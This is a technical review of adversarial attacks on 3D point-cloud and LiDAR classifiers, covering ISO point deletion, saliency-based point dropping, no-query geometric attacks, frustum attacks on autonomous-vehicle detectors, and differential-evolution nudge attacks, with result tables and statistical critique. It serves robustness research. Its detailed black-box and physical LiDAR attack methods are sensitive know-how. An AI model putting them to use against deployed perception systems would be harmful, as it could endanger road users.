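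The analogy is loose because each response depends on many cells. VoxNet's filters overlap, so a filled cell away from the edge of the grid can affect between 8 and 27 pooling blocks in each of the 32 response grids, or between 256 and 864 of the 6,912 pooled values. Removing almost any filled cell will change at least one pooled value, so nearly the whole object is critical under the deletion definition.

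For VoxNet, Wicker and Kwiatkowska computed a graded salience value for each filled cell from the responses inside the network, then normalised the values. They counted only the top 25% as critical, but this cutoff may not have mattered much, because on ModelNet40 ISO never needed to delete more than 6.5% of the filled cells. Unless ISO rejected most of the candidates it tried, it finished well before the end of the list.

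This salience comes from inside the network, which a black-box attacker can't see. Theorem 1, which lets the attacker find the critical set from queries, applies only to PointNet. Wicker and Kwiatkowska also report black-box runs against VoxNet but don't explain how they obtained salience for those runs.

The obvious substitute is to empty one filled cell at a time and use the drop in confidence as that cell's salience. The timings are loosely consistent with the attack working this way. On KITTI, the black-box attack on VoxNet took 0.28 seconds longer than the white-box one. *A Deeper Look at 3D Shape Classifiers* measured 1.3 milliseconds per grid for VoxNet, so 0.28 seconds would allow about 215 queries, which might cover a small object from a LiDAR scan. This is still a guess, and the two kinds of salience would not rank the cells identically.

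### Results

Wicker and Kwiatkowska trained both networks for 50 epochs on each dataset, then sampled 200 test objects per model. For comparison, they deleted points in random order until the label changed. The table shows the accuracy remaining when each method could delete up to the stated share of the input.

| Network | Dataset | Deletion | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
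| PointNet | ModelNet10 | Random | 86.1% | 84.0% | 83.0% | 79.2% | 60.2% |
| PointNet | ModelNet10 | ISO | 86.1% | 27% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| PointNet | ModelNet40 | Random | 82.5% | 79.4% | 78.2% | 74.3% | 35.9% |
| PointNet | ModelNet40 | ISO | 82.5% | 17.9% | 4.1% | 0% | 0% |
| PointNet | KITTI | Random | 73.0% | 72.5% | 72.0% | 68.5% | 40.5% |
| PointNet | KITTI | ISO | 73.0% | 49.5% | 37.5% | 0% | 0% |
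| VoxNet | ModelNet10 | Random | 79.8% | 72.1% | 66.9% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| VoxNet | ModelNet10 | ISO | 79.8% | 1.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VoxNet | ModelNet40 | Random | 76.1% | 60.9% | 39.1% | 12.3% | 2.0% |
| VoxNet | ModelNet40 | ISO | 76.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VoxNet | KITTI | Random | 71.5% | 55.5% | 30.0% | 13.5% | 6.5% |
| VoxNet | KITTI | ISO | 71.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On ModelNet40, deleting up to a quarter of the points at random cost PointNet about 3 percentage points of accuracy, while ISO cost it nearly 65. If the attack corrected none of the objects that PointNet had got wrong, ISO changed the label of 78% of the correctly classified ones, compared with 4% for random deletion. With 200 objects, sampling error is about 5 percentage points either way, far too small to explain the gap. (Some of the ModelNet figures, 17.9% among them, can't be an exact share of 200 objects,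 so the decimal places don't deserve much trust.)

The random baseline was also stronger than it looks. When random deletion could remove up to 95% of the input, VoxNet's accuracy on KITTI fell to 6.5%, far below the third or so expected from guessing among three classes. This is probably because deletion stopped at the first wrong label, so an object counted as misclassified even if deleting more points would have restored the correct label. Random deletion therefore had hundreds of chances to cause an error on each object, and ISO still did far better.

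In one case, PointNet relabelled a person in a winter coat and beanie as a plant after ISO removed 32 of 2,048 points (1.6%). "Occlusion" is a slightly misleading name for what ISO does, because the deleted points need not be next to each other, whereas an object in front of a scanner hides a whole region. *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (2022) lists several natural causes of missing points, such as dark surfaces, fog, and dust on the sensor, but none of these would selectively remove the 32 points that matter most to a classifier.

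Two of Wicker and Kwiatkowska's summary claims are broader than their data. They state in the abstract that, in the worst case, deleting at most 6.5% of the occupied input reduces "these networks" to zero accuracy. That figure is for VoxNet on ModelNet40. PointNet on the same dataset still had 4.1% accuracy when ISO could delete half of the points, and reached zero somewhere between 50% and 75% deletion. They also write that every model fell below 10% accuracy once ISO could manipulate half of the data, but PointNet on KITTI was still at 37.5%.

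With a budget of 25%, ISO changed only about a third of PointNet's correct labels on KITTI, compared with 78% on ModelNet40. PointNet's low starting accuracy on KITTI suggests that this gap may come from class imbalance rather than from real scans being harder to attack than clean CAD models. Wicker and Kwiatkowska don't give the proportions of cars, trucks and other objects, but if one class dominates, a network could get close to PointNet's 73% accuracy by predicting that class nearly every time. Deleting points would rarely change such a network's predictions, because they hardly depended on the points. The experiment can't distinguish this from real robustness, though a breakdown of the results by class would help.

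#### White-box and black-box times

Wicker and Kwiatkowska give separate black-box results only for the KITTI dataset. The times are the average number of seconds from the initial classification to the final adversarial example, for objects that the network initially classified correctly.

| Network | White-box ISO | Black-box ISO | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 5.06 | 24.28 | 3.54 |
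| VoxNet | 1.16 | 1.44 | 0.45 |

Without access to the network's internals, the attack on PointNet was 4.8 times slower but no less effective, as Theorem 1 predicts. For VoxNet, the slowdown was only 24%, and accuracy was zero at every budget with or without access.

An attack that takes 24 seconds on average, as the one on PointNet did, would usually have missed the 5-second cutoff used for ModelNet40, at least on similar hardware and clouds of a similar size, so the accuracy of 17.9% is best read as a white-box result. According to the paper's conclusion, "a black-box verification approach" reduced a network to zero accuracy in 4 seconds per object by changing at most 6.5% of the input, but the 6.5% comes from the ModelNet40 experiment, which has no separate black-box figures. ISO was still unusual among early attacks. It is one of only two in Naderi and Bajić's table of popular point cloud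 attacks that work without white-box access.

### Why VoxNet collapses sooner

With a budget of 25%, ISO left PointNet able to classify some objects correctly on all three datasets, but VoxNet almost none. The networks themselves must account for part of this difference, because random deletion also hurt VoxNet more. On ModelNet40, deleting a random quarter of the input lowered VoxNet's accuracy by about 15 percentage points and PointNet's by about 3. Qi and colleagues had already found a similar difference when they deleted half of the points at random.

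How each network combines its input probably explains this. In PointNet, a neighbour usually replaces a deleted critical point, so the damage is small until the attacker has removed the substitutes too. In VoxNet, each response begins as a weighted sum over a block of cells. Emptying a cell removes its whole contribution from every sum that included it, and no neighbour replaces it. VoxNet's pooling takes a maximum over eight adjacent positions, but their blocks overlap, so many of them lose the same cell at once.

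The size of the gap is less certain, because ISO had advantages against VoxNet that had nothing to do with how the network represents shapes:

- VoxNet's graded salience gives ISO a meaningful order in which to try cells. PointNet's critical set comes without a ranking.
- VoxNet is faster to run. At the speeds quoted above, a fixed time limit allows more than twice as many trials against VoxNet as against PointNet.

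A test that gave both attacks the same number of queries and an equally good ranking might well find a smaller difference. The difference is also only an average. In Wicker and Kwiatkowska's car example, ISO needed 56 deletions to fool VoxNet and 26 to fool PointNet, while random deletion needed 1,385 for VoxNet and 1,905 for PointNet.

PointNet was more robust than VoxNet, but it was the most fragile of the five point-based networks tested in *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* (2020). DGCNN was the most robust. The attack in that paper, like ISO, aims to change as few points as possible, but it uses gradients and moves or adds points instead of deleting them. Wicker and Kwiatkowska did not run ISO on DGCNN, and moving a point is different from deleting it, so the ranking may not carry over to ISO.

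#### Other tests on volumetric networks

Evidence from outside Wicker and Kwiatkowska's work is limited, and most of it concerns white-box attacks. *A Deeper Look at 3D Shape Classifiers* used gradients to push objects towards a chosen wrong class, in 400 test cases per network. The attack succeeded in 370 cases against VoxNet and 379 against PointNet, so these results don't suggest that VoxNet is weaker.

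The paper nevertheless concludes that voxel-based networks "can be fooled by imperceptible perturbations", while point-based ones are more robust. The clearest support comes from a hybrid that feeds a voxel grid into an image network. The attack on this hybrid succeeded in 399 cases and needed, on average, about a tenth of the change needed for VoxNet. The figures for VoxNet and PointNet can't show which is more robust, because VoxNet's measures changes in how full a cell is and PointNet's measures changes in coordinates.

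That experiment also allowed cells to become fractionally fuller or emptier. Wicker and Kwiatkowska object to such changes, arguing that it is unrealistic to give every empty cell in a scene a small probability of being occupied. Deletion avoids this problem because it only changes cells from filled to empty.

*A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* gives another reason why moving points is awkward against voxel networks. The study covers detectors, which locate objects in a scene as well as classifying them. Many voxel-based detectors begin by averaging the points in each cell, so all the points in a cell have the same gradient, and a gradient attack moves them all in the same way. A point that moves far enough also crosses into another cell, where the gradient used to move it no longer applies. Smaller cells make this more likely. Deleting a point never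 sends it into a neighbouring cell, so deletion is a more natural attack on these networks. The study includes a white-box version that ranks points by gradient and removes them in rounds, re-ranking the remaining points after each round, much as ISO recomputes its critical set.

More recently, Shor, Fetaya and colleagues (2025) developed a new attack for voxel grids in *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers*, though they mainly study classifiers that don't take the grid as direct input. For each object, the system fits a small neural network that reproduces the shape, and the classifier takes that network's parameters as input. Shor and colleagues found these classifiers more resistant to standard white-box attacks than ordinary ones, even without special training. They attribute this to the fitting step, which tends to smooth away small adversarial changes and increases the computation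 needed for gradients. They also found that this resistance was limited against attacks that need no gradients. ISO's black-box form needs none either, but the system would have to fit a new network for every query.

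## Choosing which points to drop without testing each one

An attacker can rank the points accurately by testing deletions with queries, but the ranking goes out of date once a few points are gone, and a new one takes about a thousand more queries. Zheng and colleagues avoided these queries by using gradients, which score every point at once but require white-box access. Naderi, Dinesh and colleagues (2022), in *No-Box Attacks on 3D Point Cloud Classification*, predicted the important points from the shape of the cloud, without querying the target.

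### The gradient saliency map

Zheng and colleagues define a point's contribution as the rise in the classifier's loss L when that point is deleted, where L is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the true class. A gradient can't measure this directly because it describes the effect of a very small change, and a point can't be partly deleted. They therefore replace deletion with a shift towards the centre of the cloud, which can be arbitrarily small. They reason that the outer points carry the object's shape, while the centre reveals little about the class because it is in the same place for every cloud after centring.

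Moving points to the centre was tested as a substitute for deleting them, using thousands of pairs of clouds. In each pair, one cloud had 100 of its 1,024 points deleted and the other had the same 100 moved to the centre. PointNet gave both clouds the same label in more than 95% of pairs. This is weak evidence for randomly chosen points, because either change usually leaves the label the same, but the agreement was as high for points chosen by saliency.

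Let c be the centre, whose coordinates are the medians of the cloud's coordinates, and let rᵢ be the distance from c to point xᵢ. If ∇ᵢL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the point's three coordinates, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂rᵢ = ∇ᵢL · (xᵢ − c) / rᵢ

Moving the point inwards by a small distance δ changes the loss by about −δ ∂L/∂rᵢ. Zheng and colleagues then rescale the distance as ρᵢ = rᵢ⁻ᵅ, which grows as the point moves inwards, and differentiate with respect to ρᵢ instead:

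∂L/∂ρᵢ = −(1/α) (∂L/∂rᵢ) rᵢ¹⁺ᵅ

The factor 1/α is the same for every point, so they drop it. The saliency score is

sᵢ = −(∂L/∂rᵢ) rᵢ¹⁺ᵅ

They set α to 1, which gives extra weight to points far from the centre. For example, if one point is at distance 0.8 with ∂L/∂r = −0.5 and another is at distance 0.4 with ∂L/∂r = −1, moving either point to the centre would raise the loss by 0.4, assuming the slopes stay constant. But the first point's saliency score is 0.32, and the second's is 0.16.

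The attack repeats three steps until it has used up its point budget:

1. Run the network forwards and backwards once to get the gradients for all the remaining points.
2. Recompute the centre and the scores.
3. Delete the five points with the highest scores.

The printed pseudocode deletes the lowest-scoring points at this step, but the text makes clear that this is an error. Deleting 200 points takes 40 rounds. An attacker who tested deleting each remaining point individually before every round would need about 37,100 queries to delete the same number.

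The table shows accuracy on ModelNet40 after deleting 200 of 1,024 points. The critical-set strategy applies only to PointNet.

| Network | Random | Best critical-set strategy | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 87.7% | 58.1% | 44.3% |
| PointNet++ | about 88–90% | – | 58.5% |
| DGCNN | about 89–91% | – | 64.2% |

The gap was wider on 3D-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits converted to point clouds. PointNet's accuracy there was 94.8% with random deletion, 80.0% with the critical-set strategy and 49.2% with the saliency map. Drop100 and Drop200, the versions that delete 100 and 200 points, have since become standard tests.

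The deleted points tend to form clusters and sometimes make up a whole part of the object, such as the base of a lamp. Zheng and colleagues note that people also see some of the resulting clouds as different objects. The new label is hard to call a mistake in those cases, so the accuracy figures somewhat overstate how badly the networks fail.

### Why the critical set ranks points poorly

The critical set is unranked, so an attacker who can delete 200 points from a cloud of 1,024 may have to choose among more than 400 candidates. Levi and Gilboa point out that once the critical points run out, the order of the remaining points is random.

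The best critical-set strategy in the table breaks the ties by counting how many features each point supplies. It deletes the points with the highest counts, then recomputes the set. But the count doesn't reflect how strongly each feature affects the true class, or how far the feature's value falls when the next-best point supplies it instead.

The point-detachment attack of Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets*, takes both into account. For feature j, let Δⱼ be the gap between the largest and second-largest values in the cloud. Let gᵢⱼ be the gradient of the true class's probability with respect to point i's value of that feature, which is zero unless point i supplies the maximum. The importance of point i is

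Iᵢ = Σⱼ gᵢⱼ Δⱼ

In the four-point car example, the score was s = 3f₁ + 2f₂ + f₃. If we use s in place of the probability, the importance of a is 3 × (5 − 4) = 3, that of b is 2 × (4 − 3) = 2, that of c is 1 × (6 − 3) = 3, and that of d is 0. Deleting any one of these points lowers s by exactly its importance, whereas counting features would give a, b and c one each. In a real network the match is only approximate, because the final layers are not linear.

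The attack deletes the most important point and recomputes the ranking after every deletion. It needs white-box access to the gradients and to the features before max pooling. PointNet's accuracy fell from 89.20% to 78.89% after 40 deletions, 69.32% after 100 and 67.58% after 200.

This is surprisingly weak for such a carefully computed score, since counting features did more damage with 200 deletions in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. Each team trained its own networks, which may explain some of the difference. Another possible reason is that a point in a dense region usually has a close substitute, so its Δⱼ is small and the attack drops isolated points elsewhere instead. The saliency map ignores substitutes, so an attack that uses it may be more likely to strip a whole region.

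A result from Levi and Gilboa fits this explanation. They ranked points by the sum of the absolute values of their features before max pooling, which measures what a point could contribute if others were removed. In their deletion test on PointNet, where a lower score means more damage, this ranking scored 39.20, compared with 61.95 for plain gradients and 64.08 for critical points.

### Saliency compared with queries

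The assumption that the centre is uninformative isn't strictly true. *InfoCons* reports that PointNet classifies a cloud of 1,024 points all at the origin as a guitar, with 99.2% confidence. This probably matters little while most of the object is still in place. A more serious criticism in the same paper is that the saliency score favours corners and picks similar points for very different networks. That suggests the score depends on the object's geometry as well as what the network has learned.

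*InfoCons* also compares the saliency map with LIME3D, a ranking that needs access only to the classifier's scores. *Surrogate Model-Based Explainability Methods for Point Cloud NNs* (2021) describes this kind of method, which deletes groups of points in different combinations, records the classifier's score for the class each time, and fits a linear regression that gives each group a weight. Clouds with fewer groups missing count for more in the fit.

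Dropping 500 of 1,024 points reduced DGCNN's accuracy to 79.86% with the saliency map recomputed over 20 rounds, 67.99% with LIME3D at 100 queries per cloud, and 45.22% with LIME3D at 1,000 queries. On these figures, an attacker without gradients can lower accuracy more than one who has them, using slightly fewer queries than it would take to test deleting each point once.

The saliency figure is suspicious, though, because Zheng and colleagues reduced DGCNN's accuracy to 64.2% by deleting only 200 points. The version in *InfoCons* was probably much weaker than the original. The comparison is evidence that queries can rank points well, but weaker evidence that gradients rank them badly.

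### Predicting drop points from geometry

If a point's saliency depends heavily on its position in the object, an attacker may be able to estimate that saliency without using the target network. Naderi and colleagues connected each point to its nearest neighbours, giving closer neighbours more weight, and computed 14 features. In the table, a "second difference" is a weighted sum of the differences between a point's value and its neighbours' values.

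| Feature | What it measures | Significant for |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | Distance from the point to the weighted average of its neighbours; high at edges and corners | All three networks |
| f₂, f₃, f₄ | x, y and z coordinates of that average | All three |
| f₅, f₆, f₇ | Second differences of the x, y and z coordinates | None |
| f₈ | Average of f₁ over the neighbours | PointNet++ and DGCNN |
| f₉ | Second difference of f₁ | All three |
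| f₁₀ | Distance from the centroid of the cloud | All three |
| f₁₁ | Number of points within a radius of 0.1 | All three |
| f₁₂ | Distance between the point and its position in a smoothed copy of the cloud | All three |
| f₁₃ | Average of f₁₂ over the neighbours | All three |
| f₁₄ | Second difference of f₁₂ | All three |

They calculated saliency scores for PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN on the ModelNet40 training set, rescaled them to run from 0 to 1, and used linear regression to predict them from the features. They kept the features whose coefficients differed from zero at the 5% significance level. For PointNet, fitted to the 150 highest-scoring points of each object, the formula is

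z = −42.295f₁ + 0.007f₂ + 0.006f₃ − 0.007f₄ + 4.904f₉ + 0.623f₁₀ + 0.010f₁₁ − 3.055f₁₂ + 11.470f₁₃ + 0.160f₁₄

The attacker computes z for every point and deletes all at once those with the highest values. For the main experiment, Naderi and colleagues averaged the coefficients from the three networks. The attack needs no queries to the target, but fitting the formula requires training data and at least one surrogate model.

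The regressions were fitted only to points already known to have high saliency scores, and they explained about 94% of the variation among those points (R²). The attack has to pick those points out of the whole cloud. On that task, the 200 points with the highest predictions included just over half of the true top 200. Some of the predictability is also built into the saliency score, which contains a power of the distance from the centre. As expected, f₁₀, the distance from the centroid, helps to predict the score for every network.

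The deletion results are more convincing because they don't depend on how well the formula reproduces saliency. Naderi and colleagues report them as success rates, but for PointConv, a fourth network that played no part in the averaged formula, the success rate and the accuracy under attack add up to exactly 100%. The "successes" therefore include clouds that the network got wrong before the attack. Assuming the same holds for the other networks, subtracting the published rates from 100% gives these accuracies on ModelNet40:

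| Target | Points deleted | Random | No-query formula | White-box saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 100 | 86.2% | 78.2% | 60.0% |
| PointNet | 200 | 85.9% | 61.9% | 33.0% |
| PointNet++ | 100 | 88.3% | 82.5% | 80.3% |
| PointNet++ | 200 | 88.6% | 74.3% | 61.8% |
| DGCNN | 100 | 89.8% | 77.9% | 74.5% |
| DGCNN | 200 | 88.7% | 64.9% | 56.5% |
| PointConv | 100 | 89.0% | 81.9% | 78.0% |
| PointConv | 200 | 88.1% | 69.9% | 64.1% |

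Random deletion barely changed PointConv's accuracy, which was 88.47% before any attack. With 200 deletions, the formula lowered it by 18.6 percentage points and the white-box attack by 24.3. The formula did much worse relative to the white-box attack on PointNet, where it caused less than half as many errors beyond those from random deletion.

The formula works best when the attacker has a surrogate but can't access the target. Naderi and colleagues tested all 12 pairings of one of the four networks as the surrogate and another as the target, deleting 100 points each time. In every pairing, fitting the formula to the surrogate caused more errors than deleting the points most salient to the surrogate. For example, with PointNet as the surrogate and PointConv as the target, the error rate was 20.31% with the formula and 15.61% with saliency. The formula was also faster, taking 0.06 seconds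 per cloud instead of 1.41.

### What the attacker gives up

A deletion query measures how much the classifier's score actually changes when points are removed. The saliency map estimates that change from a gradient, which the attacker needs the network's weights to compute. The geometric formula needs neither weights nor queries, but it can't adapt to a target classifier that relies on unusual points.

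Both methods also delete a fixed number of points. Drop200 removes 200 points even from an object whose label changes after 20, whereas ISO stops at the first wrong label and restores any points whose deletion was unnecessary. An attacker who makes no queries also doesn't find out whether the attack worked.

The attacker could fix much of this with a few queries, by deleting points in the order given by the formula, five at a time, and checking the label after each step. Deleting 200 points this way would take at most 40 queries and require only label access.

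### Point dropping in 2025 and 2026

Deleting points is now less popular than moving them, which has received the most attention according to *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective* (2026). Recent work on deletion mostly targets LiDAR detectors, and much of it still relies on gradients or saliency. For example, *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) greedily removes the most salient points and updates the saliency map after each removal.

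*LiDAR-SHIELD* (Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for testing detectors, ranks points by the length of the loss gradient. Unlike Zheng and colleagues' score, this length is never negative, so it can't show whether a point helps or misleads the detector. For attackers without access to gradients, the toolkit offers a genetic algorithm instead of a query-based version of the deletion attack.

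*Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, 2026) is the closest successor to the no-query formula. It combines gradients from thousands of driving scenes into one saliency map for each class of object, such as cars. An attacker can prepare the map in advance using other detectors and apply it to a new object without computing that object's gradients. The attack uses the map to choose frustums, which are one-degree-wide wedges of the scanner's view, and removes or shifts all the target's points inside them. This is closer to what an attacker could do physically by firing a laser at the scanner.

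On nearby cars in KITTI, deleting or shifting the points in 30 frustums chosen by the map reduced the detector's recall, the share of real cars it found, to zero. The attack needed 50 frustums to do the same when they were chosen at random. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on LiDAR, removes points without ranking them. It aims a wedge at the centre of the target and randomly removes points inside the wedge, with a probability that depends on the wedge's width.

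## Differential evolution: moving a few points

An attacker who deletes points chooses from a finite list. Moving points is a harder search because the attacker must also decide where to put each one, and an attacker with only score access has no gradient to give a direction. Zhao and colleagues therefore used differential evolution (DE), which needs only a rating for each attempt. They called the result a nudge attack and modelled it on an earlier attack that fools image classifiers by changing a single pixel.

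### One round of differential evolution

Storn and Price (1997) designed differential evolution (DE) for functions that are difficult or impossible to differentiate. DE keeps a pool of candidates, each a list of numbers describing one possible solution, and rates them with a fitness function. The obvious fitness is the classifier's probability for the target class in a targeted attack, and one minus its probability for the true class in an untargeted attack.

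In the version that Zhao and colleagues print, each round goes through the pool and does three things for every candidate:

1. **Mutation.** Pick two members of the pool at random, r₁ and r₂, and add a fraction m of their difference to the best candidate: t = best + m(r₁ − r₂).
2. **Crossover.** Build a trial candidate that takes each entry from t with probability CR and otherwise from the current candidate.
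3. **Selection.** Send the trial to the classifier. If its fitness is higher than the current candidate's, it takes that candidate's place in the next round.

Suppose each candidate is a new position for one point. The best so far is (0.4, 0.1, −0.2), the two random members are r₁ = (0.6, 0.0, 0.3) and r₂ = (0.2, 0.2, 0.1), and m is 0.5. Then

r₁ − r₂ = (0.4, −0.2, 0.2)

t = (0.4, 0.1, −0.2) + 0.5 × (0.4, −0.2, 0.2) = (0.6, 0.0, −0.1)

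If the current candidate is (−0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and crossover takes the first and third entries from t, the trial is (0.6, 0.5, −0.1). If the classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.71 for the current candidate and 0.64 for the trial, the trial replaces the current candidate, even if another member of the pool has already reached 0.50. Because each trial is compared only with the candidate it would replace, the pool stays varied for longer.

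The differences also set the step size. At first the candidates are scattered, so the differences are large and the trials are far apart. As the candidates gather in one region, the differences shrink and the search becomes finer. Storn and Price contrast this with older evolutionary methods, which draw their steps from a distribution fixed in advance.

Their basic version mutates a random member of the pool instead of the best one. Mutating the best member usually finds a decent solution sooner, but it makes the whole pool more likely to converge on that solution before finding a better one.

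### The one-pixel attack

In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) used DE to choose a pixel and its new colour. Each candidate has five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its red, green and blue values. They used a pool of 400 candidates, up to 100 rounds, a scale factor of 0.5 and no crossover.

Their printed mutation formula adds the two random members instead of subtracting one from the other. This is presumably a misprint, since they call it the usual DE formula. With a factor of 0.5, adding them would roughly double typical coordinates and put most of the new pixels outside the image.

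Depending on the network, the attack changed the label of 64% to 73% of images from a noisy version of CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel pictures in 10 classes. On the original CIFAR-10, it changed the label of 23% to 35% of the images that the network had classified correctly. On larger photographs from ImageNet, the rate was 16%. The average number of queries per image ranged from 12,400 to 25,600.

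Su and colleagues also tried changing random pixels to random colours. This worked on 49.70%, 41.72% and 15.57% of the noisy images for the three networks, compared with 68.71%, 72.85% and 63.53% for DE. The paper gives two different budgets for the random search, 100 attempts per image and 80,000 evaluations, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from evolution. If the random search had only 100 attempts, DE could try far more changes per image.

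### From pixels to points

Zhao and colleagues wanted an attack that changes very few points because an attacker with a laser, or with small reflective objects near the target, can disturb only a small part of a LiDAR scan. They cite an estimate that a laser can fake about 100 points, 60 of them reliably. Their budgets of 1 and 10 points are well below those numbers, but they also tested budgets of 150 and 200. The attack only moves existing points, so a defender can't detect it by counting them.

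The nudge attack paper describes its algorithm as the same one used in Su and colleagues' one-pixel attack, but the two differ. The nudge attack mutates the best member of the pool instead of a random one, includes crossover, which the one-pixel attack leaves out, and uses a smaller pool of 100 for only 10 rounds.

The paper doesn't explain how a candidate records which points to move. The pseudocode gives each candidate one entry per point in the budget, so an entry must hold more than one number. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) describes an image candidate as a pixel position plus its perturbation. The closest equivalent for a point cloud is the point's index plus three numbers for its displacement or new position. A candidate would then have 4 numbers for one point, 40 for 10 points and 600 for 150.

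If this is right, the analogy with images is imperfect. Pixels with similar coordinates are close together, but points 500 and 501 in an unordered cloud may be on opposite sides of the object. Mutating an index therefore picks a more or less random point.

For PointNet this may not matter much. Removing one point usually has little effect on the feature vector, so moving almost any point is much like adding one at its new position. The search is then mainly over the three coordinates of that position, and a grid with ten positions along each axis has only 1,000 of them.

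The paper also gives no limits on the coordinates, range for the initial pool, values for m or CR, or distances for the evolved clouds, so readers can't tell how far a point may move or how visible the changes were. Mutation can carry a point outside the range of the initial pool unless the program clips it. An attack that can put a point anywhere will succeed more often than one that must keep it near the surface.

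The crossover step in the nudge attack's pseudocode has a flaw that affects the one-point attack. If crossover treats each point as a unit, there is only one entry to exchange, so the trial is either the whole mutant or an exact copy of the current candidate, and a copy wastes a query. At a CR of 0.7, the default in the Python library SciPy, 30% of the trials would be copies. Storn and Price prevent this by always taking at least one entry from the mutant, but the pseudocode omits that rule.

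### Queries and access

Zhao and colleagues' settings give a total of 1,100 queries per cloud, though they don't report this number. Rating the initial pool takes 100 queries, and ten rounds of 100 trials each take another 1,000. SciPy's documentation uses the same formula, the number of rounds plus one, multiplied by the pool size.

This total assumes the attacker stores the fitness of every candidate. Taken literally, the pseudocode re-evaluates the current candidate at each comparison, which would nearly double the number of queries. An attacker who stops at the first wrong label would need fewer queries, possibly fewer than 100 if a member of the initial pool already fools the classifier.

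The attack uses less than a tenth of the one-pixel attack's average number of queries, and close to the 1,025 queries of a single deletion pass over a 1,024-point cloud. The number of queries is the same for every point budget, so moving 150 points takes no more queries than moving one, although the search has to optimize far more values.

Zhao and colleagues chose the small number of rounds because the attack converged after a few, and more rounds brought only a marginal improvement. Enlarging the pool helped more than adding rounds. In a version that mutates the best member, fast convergence may mean that the pool has gathered around a poor solution. SciPy's documentation recommends a larger pool, a larger mutation factor and less crossover to improve the chance of finding the best solution, though these changes slow convergence.

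The abstract calls the attack "decision-based", which is misleading because the term usually means that an attack uses only predicted labels, and this fitness function needs class probabilities. With labels alone, DE could only search at random until a trial changed the label.

### Results on ModelNet40

The table compares DE's success rates with those of the white-box gradient version. For targeted attacks, Zhao and colleagues picked a wrong class at random.

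| Goal | Network | Points moved | DE | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | PointNet | 1 | 32.67% | 25.00% |
| Untargeted | PointNet | 10 | 63.36% | 61.65% |
| Untargeted | PointNet | 150 | 89.10% | 97.42% |
| Untargeted | DGCNN | 1 | 66.33% | 36.54% |
| Untargeted | DGCNN | 10 | 87.12% | 90.00% |
| Untargeted | DGCNN | 150 | 97.02% | 97.31% |
| Targeted | PointNet | 1 | 19.84% | 11.54% |
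| Targeted | PointNet | 10 | 37.74% | 35.77% |
| Targeted | PointNet | 150 | 65.75% | 43.08% |
| Targeted | DGCNN | 1 | 17.82% | 3.85% |
| Targeted | DGCNN | 10 | 48.51% | 69.62% |
| Targeted | DGCNN | 150 | 79.20% | 85.00% |

When only one point is moved, DE has a higher success rate than the gradient attack in all four comparisons, even though it uses less information about the network. DE also did better on ModelNet10, where untargeted one-point attacks succeeded on 20.79% of clouds against PointNet and 80.19% against DGCNN, compared with 12.30% and 35.38% for the gradient attack. The results are mixed when more points can be moved.

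A weak baseline makes it hard to tell how much of this is due to evolution. Moving one random point about as far as the gradient attack does changed PointNet's label 12.01% of the time, but this appears to be a single attempt per cloud. DE makes 100 random attempts just to fill its initial pool. The fair comparison would be with the best of 1,100 random moves, which the paper doesn't report.

Another result suggests that one-point attacks aren't very specific to the network. When Zhao and colleagues made one-point attacks with PointNet's gradients and tried them on DGCNN, 33.5% succeeded, almost as many as when they used DGCNN's own gradients. An attacker with a surrogate could first try a cloud made this way, using one query, and start DE from it if it fails. Similarly, when a problem has a preliminary solution, Storn and Price suggest building the initial pool by adding random deviations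 to it.

### The size of the sample

Zhao and colleagues state that they used 256 test clouds unless they specify otherwise. The DE results don't fit that number. All six untargeted rates in the table are fractions of 101, with the extra decimals cut off instead of rounded:

- PointNet: 33/101, 64/101 and 90/101
- DGCNN: 67/101, 88/101 and 98/101

None of these percentages corresponds to a whole number of successes out of 256. Only about one in a hundred two-decimal percentages would correspond to a whole number of successes out of 101, so six matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence. The untargeted DE rates on ModelNet10 also fit a total of 101.

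The targeted success rates support the same explanation. The DGCNN rates are consistent with 101 clouds, and the PointNet rates with 257 (51, 97 and 169 successes). These totals are one more than 100 and 256, so the program probably processed one cloud too many each time, and most of the DE tests probably had a planned limit of 100. This is inferred from the arithmetic and is not stated in the paper.

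A smaller sample makes the rates less certain. The 95% margin of error for a rate p measured on n clouds is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For the one-point attack on PointNet, the margin is 5.7 percentage points with 256 clouds and 9.1 with 101. With 101 clouds, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 42%.

Taking 101 clouds for DE and 256 for gradients, and treating the samples as independent, the differences between the two attacks look like this:

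| Untargeted attack | DE minus gradient | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet, 1 point | +7.7 points | ±10.6 |
| PointNet, 150 points | −8.3 points | ±6.4 |
| DGCNN, 1 point | +29.8 points | ±10.9 |

DE's advantage over the gradient attack on PointNet could therefore be due to chance. Its advantage on DGCNN is much too large to be due to chance, and the gradient attack's lead at 150 points probably isn't due to chance either.

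### Why evolution can beat gradients at one point

DE sometimes beats an attack that uses gradients, which seems odd. Zhao and colleagues suggest that PointNet's design limits how much noise each point passes on, and that DE does better on PointNet because it doesn't need gradient information. But when only one point is moved, DE's lead is far larger on DGCNN, so this can't be the main reason.

A better explanation is how the gradient attack chooses its points. It adds up the gradients over several steps, picks the points with the largest totals, and only then starts moving them. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny movement, but a successful one-point attack usually needs a large one. A point that has a small gradient where it is may still do a lot of damage somewhere else. DE can find such points because it tests the full move, with the point and its destination chosen together.

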